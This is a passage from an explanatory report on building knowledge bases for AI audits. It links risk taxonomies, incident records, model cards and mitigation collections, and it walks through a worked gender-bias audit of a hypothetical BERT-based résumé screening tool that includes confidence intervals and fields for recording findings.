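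IBM's *ai atlas nexus* page describes a single structure that covers risks and particular systems, models and evaluations. The Lucy Family Institute's *University of Notre Dame and IBM Research build tools for AI governance* reports that the tool has also gained BenchmarkCards, a collection of standard descriptions of tests. But IBM's listed taxonomies and resources don't include an incident database or AVID's reports. An auditor could get from "bias" to a suitable test, but would have to add the Amazon case and the BERT entry by hand.

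Vejsbjerg and colleagues cite 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback as evidence of interest. They did not test whether the suggested risks or controls were right.

The link from risks to tests may be the hardest to fill in. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, specialist audit firms don't disclose their risk categories or how they put them into practice, and the second omission matters more. The Eticas taxonomy, now part of IBM's tool, divides ten broad risks into 70 narrower subjects for tests. Laws are easier to add because they are public. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the MIT team and CSET have matched more than 1,000 governance documents to shared lists of risks, sectors and stages of development.

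### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's reporting form could supply new incidents in a consistent format. To design it, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: two incident databases, a scheme for classifying AI systems, and a portal for product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

The seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, the AI system's role in the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Most of the information that would connect an incident to other records is optional:

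| Kind of entry | Matching criterion on the OECD form | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Title, description and supporting material | Yes |
| Risk type | Type of harm | Yes |
| System | Name and version | No |
| Model version | Whether and how the model contributed | No |
| Dataset | Whether and how the training data contributed | No |
| Test | Steps to reproduce the incident | No |
| Mitigation | Action taken | No |

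Someone could therefore complete every mandatory field without naming the system. This makes sense for a form that anyone can use, since a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know which product scored the application, let alone its version. But Perset and colleagues allow others to make more criteria mandatory. Since the form also asks whether the person reporting works for the developer, a regulator could require the version and the name of the base model from developers only.

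### Two collections of mitigations

A knowledge base should also help an auditor recommend a fix. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and gave each a unique identifier. They sorted all but 16 into 23 subcategories under four headings: governance, technical safeguards, operations and transparency.

Seven of the 13 documents explicitly match measures to risks, and they supply 539 of the 831 measures. For the other 292, somebody would have to infer the link or create it. The names of measures can also be misleading. Saeri and colleagues found that writers use "red teaming", which usually means attacking a system to find its faults, for different activities done by different people. An auditor who reads that a vendor has done red teaming should ask what the vendor did.

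Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, started from events instead of advice. They gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used a language model to extract the responses that the articles described. It found responses in 6,893 of them. Many did not fit the MIT categories, so the team added nine subcategories and four headings:

- corrective and restrictive actions
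- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

The new subcategories account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels the team assigned, or 40%. This suggests that published guidance leaves out much of what happens after a failure, such as lawsuits and withdrawn features. But the extended taxonomy describes how organisations respond whether or not the response helps, so it includes responses that mitigate nothing, such as denying the problem. Several articles can also cover the same incident, so the counts partly reflect press interest.

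Neither collection shows which mitigations work. To find out, an auditor would need the last link in the first table, which connects a mitigation to a test of its effect.

### A hiring tool built on BERT

Suppose a vendor has fine-tuned bert-base-uncased to score résumés, and a large employer uses the tool to shortlist everyone above a fixed score. The tool, the employer and all the test results below are invented, but the records about the model are real.

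The auditor takes the scope from MIT's subdomains 1.1 and 1.3. The audit therefore checks whether the tool puts women at an unfair disadvantage (1.1) and whether it is less accurate for women (1.3), for instance because it overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. A full audit would also cover privacy, security and recruiters' reliance on the scores.

Documented incidents help the auditor decide what to test first. Amazon's tool reportedly marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", which is a good reason to start with gender and wording. The Uber case is less similar, but it shows how unequal accuracy can put people out of work. Golpayegani and colleagues' other real case is a Spanish police system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. Officers could raise a score they thought too low, but an external audit found that they mostly trusted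 it despite warning signs. The auditor of the hiring tool should therefore check how often recruiters overrule it.

For some hiring tools, gender may not be the obvious priority. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) measured how applicants' characteristics affect hiring decisions by newer language models. In the ten base models it tested, being a woman had no effect or slightly helped, while being over 40 counted against applicants in five. The auditor should add age to the list and be prepared for a gap in either direction.

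The next step is to look for leads in the records on the base model. Hugging Face wrote the card, Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)*, because the team that released BERT had not written one. It includes the model's five likeliest endings for two sentences:

| Sentence | Likeliest endings |
|---|---|
| "The man worked as a …" | carpenter, waiter, barber, mechanic, salesman |
| "The woman worked as a …" | nurse, waitress, maid, prostitute, cook |

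AVID-2022-V001 adds two measurements of similar stereotypes, one of which concerns professions. Based on this record and the card, the auditor decides to test the tool on a job that the model associates with men, and chooses applications for trainee mechanics.

The training data's documentation gives a weaker lead. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books in BookCorpus were unique and that 26% were romance novels, a much larger share than in a newer version of the collection. Romance novels could plausibly teach a model stereotypes about men and women, but the paper did not test this. BookCorpus also contains little non-fiction, so the auditor might check whether the tool handles the clipped style of a résumé.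 The vendor's fine-tuning data is likely to be more informative, and only the vendor can supply it.

### Testing the tool itself

None of these leads is evidence about the hiring tool, so the auditor draws a random sample of 200 men and 200 women from last year's applicants and runs their résumés through the current version. The tool shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%). The women's rate is 0.67 times the men's.

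The difference is 10 percentage points. A standard formula gives its 95% confidence interval:

*difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shortlisting rates and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the groups. The square root comes to 0.043, so the interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. (The score method that Rao and colleagues used would give nearly the same answer here.)

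The interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 points, and those extremes would be very different problems. The result applies only to this version, this job, this cut-off score and applicants like these.

Whether the tool fails the audit depends on the criterion. Suppose the auditor had required in advance that the women's rate be at least four-fifths of the men's, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978. The observed ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.94. The auditor can report that the sample fell short of the criterion, but can't be confident that the tool would fall short among all applicants. If the same rates held in a sample of about 730 men and 730 women, the whole interval would be below 0.8.

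The gap also has several possible causes. The women in the sample might have been less qualified, or the tool might have reacted to words that have nothing to do with ability. Two more tests help to separate these explanations:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A panel judges the same résumés without knowing the applicants' gender | The panel finds 80 men and 80 women qualified; the tool shortlists 50 of those men and 34 of those women |
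| The auditor replaces gendered names and words in the women's résumés with men's versions | The tool shortlists 54 of the 200 instead of 40 |

Given the panel's judgement, a difference in qualifications is an unlikely cause. The judgement also helps answer the question under 1.3. The tool finds 63% of the qualified men but only 43% of the qualified women, a gap of 20 points with an interval of about 5 to 35. The panel could share the tool's biases, for example by undervaluing applicants with career breaks, so agreement between its members is worth checking.

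In the wording test, 18 women gained a place on the shortlist and four lost one. If gendered wording made no difference, gains and losses should be roughly equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. The auditor should also make some neutral edits to check whether any rewording changes the scores. If neutral edits don't change them, the tool scores identical qualifications differently according to gender, which is much stronger evidence of discrimination than the original gap.

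### Finding the cause and a repair

The wording test doesn't show whether the fault comes from BERT or the vendor's data. To find out, the vendor could fine-tune a different base model on the same data. If the gap persists, the vendor's data is the more likely cause. If it shrinks, BERT probably contributed.

The vendor might propose to repair BERT first. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), training BERT further on text with a balance of male and female terms reduced a score for its bias between "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08. But that score measures the base model, and a fairer base model doesn't guarantee a fairer hiring tool. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* examined a similar task, predicting people's occupations from online biographies, and found that reducing the original model's bias had little effect on the results after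 fine-tuning.

The vendor should therefore repeat all three tests on the repaired tool, with some new résumés. Until then, the employer could stop using the cut-off score and have recruiters read every application.

### Recording the result

An auditor who leaves the result in a private report helps one employer. For others to reuse it, the record needs enough detail to repeat the test and links to the records that prompted it:

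| Field | Entry in the knowledge base |
|---|---|
| Finding | A permanent identifier, the date and the auditor's name |
| System | The tool's name, version and cut-off score |
| Model version | google-bert/bert-base-uncased, with the code for the exact files |
| Datasets | The vendor's fine-tuning data; BookCorpus and Wikipedia through the base model |
| Risk types | MIT 1.1 and 1.3; AVID's group fairness as a broader match |
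| Tests | Sampling method, job, edits to the résumés, all counts and intervals |
| Related incidents | AI Incident Database 37 and AIAAIC0756, marked "similar harm" |
| Related flaw | AVID-2022-V001, marked "possible cause, not confirmed" |
| Mitigation | Cut-off suspended; retraining proposed but not yet tested |
| Expiry | The next change to the tool, its data or the cut-off score |

The labels on the links prevent serious misreadings. Without "similar harm", a reader could think the vendor's tool had caused the Amazon incident, and without "not confirmed", they could take the finding as proof that BERT's bias carries over.

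If the employer used this version to reject real applicants, the finding may also describe an incident. The auditor or employer could then file a separate report on the OECD's form and complete the optional fields. Filing that form is distinct from any legal duty to report.

### The same audit with a source missing

If the auditor had no risk repository and worked from the Amazon case alone, the obvious test would be whether the tool marks down women's résumés. The auditor might never ask a panel to identify the qualified applicants, and so might never learn that the tool overlooks more than half of the qualified women.

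Without incident records, the auditor would still have "unfair discrimination" on the list but would know less about how it might happen. The auditor might test only by swapping first names, and Amazon's tool could have passed that test.

Without the card and the AVID entry, the auditor might have tested the tool on applications for office jobs, where the gap could be smaller. The vendor might also have cleaned only its own data, with no reason to suspect the base model. Other companies that use BERT would have no reason to look at the finding, because nothing would connect it to their products.

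The BookCorpus documentation contributed least to the audit. Leaving it out would not have changed any of the three tests, though it could help the vendor trace the stereotypes to their source. It would be more useful in a copyright audit, since Bandy and Vincent found hundreds of books in BookCorpus whose licences appear to forbid this kind of copying.

Leaving out the test of the tool itself would damage the audit most, because an auditor with only the records could write a convincing report about Amazon, BERT and romance novels without establishing anything about this vendor's product.

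### Missing entries, inherited flaws and old versions

A lack of reported flaws is little evidence of safety, but a buyer who finds none could easily take it as good news. The knowledge base should therefore have separate values for "tested, no fault found", "tested, fault found" and "not tested". Entries marked "tested, no fault found" should include the test and sample size, because a trial with 20 résumés would miss most gaps between groups.

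Links between models create the opposite danger, that software will attribute a model's flaw to all its descendants. Hugging Face's card for BERT encourages this by stating that the model's bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final models' bias. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier research as mixed, with some studies finding almost no relation between a model's bias before and after fine-tuning. A knowledge base should therefore record a flaw only for the model in which somebody measured it, and recommend testing that model's descendants.

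Records also go out of date. AVID published its BERT entry on 23 December 2022 and hasn't modified it since. The entry may still be accurate, since many people use the same files, but a reader can't tell whether anyone has checked. Each finding should include the exact system version and the date of the last check. When the system changes, the knowledge base should mark the finding as unverified but keep it, because some customers may still be using the old version.

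### Misuse and unpaid upkeep

Publishing a flaw can help people exploit it. If the auditor lists every word that raises a score, applicants can add those words to their résumés. Publishing a way to hide instructions in a résumé would be even more dangerous. When Bandy and Vincent obtained BookCorpus through a security hole in its creators' website, they told the creators about it and left the details out of their paper. An auditor could likewise tell the vendor first, publish the type and size of the flaw, and hold back working attacks until a fixed date, so that the vendor can't delay publication forever. There is less reason to keep a finding of bias secret, since rejected applicants may need it to challenge a decision.

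Few people are paid to do this work. Agarwal and Nene found that a few people had submitted much of the AI Incident Database. If they left, the database would receive fewer reports, and readers could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. AIRO and VAIR depended on temporary research grants. Their creators have since had the terms accepted into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a larger resource maintained by a community group at the web standards body W3C, so other people can now keep the terms up to date.

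Automation can do only part of this work. Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract mitigations and found that the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted them. The models were more useful for suggesting categories that a person then checked. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to check a link before an audit relies on it. The price of an audit could include this work, so that the client pays for filing the finding and for a check a year later.
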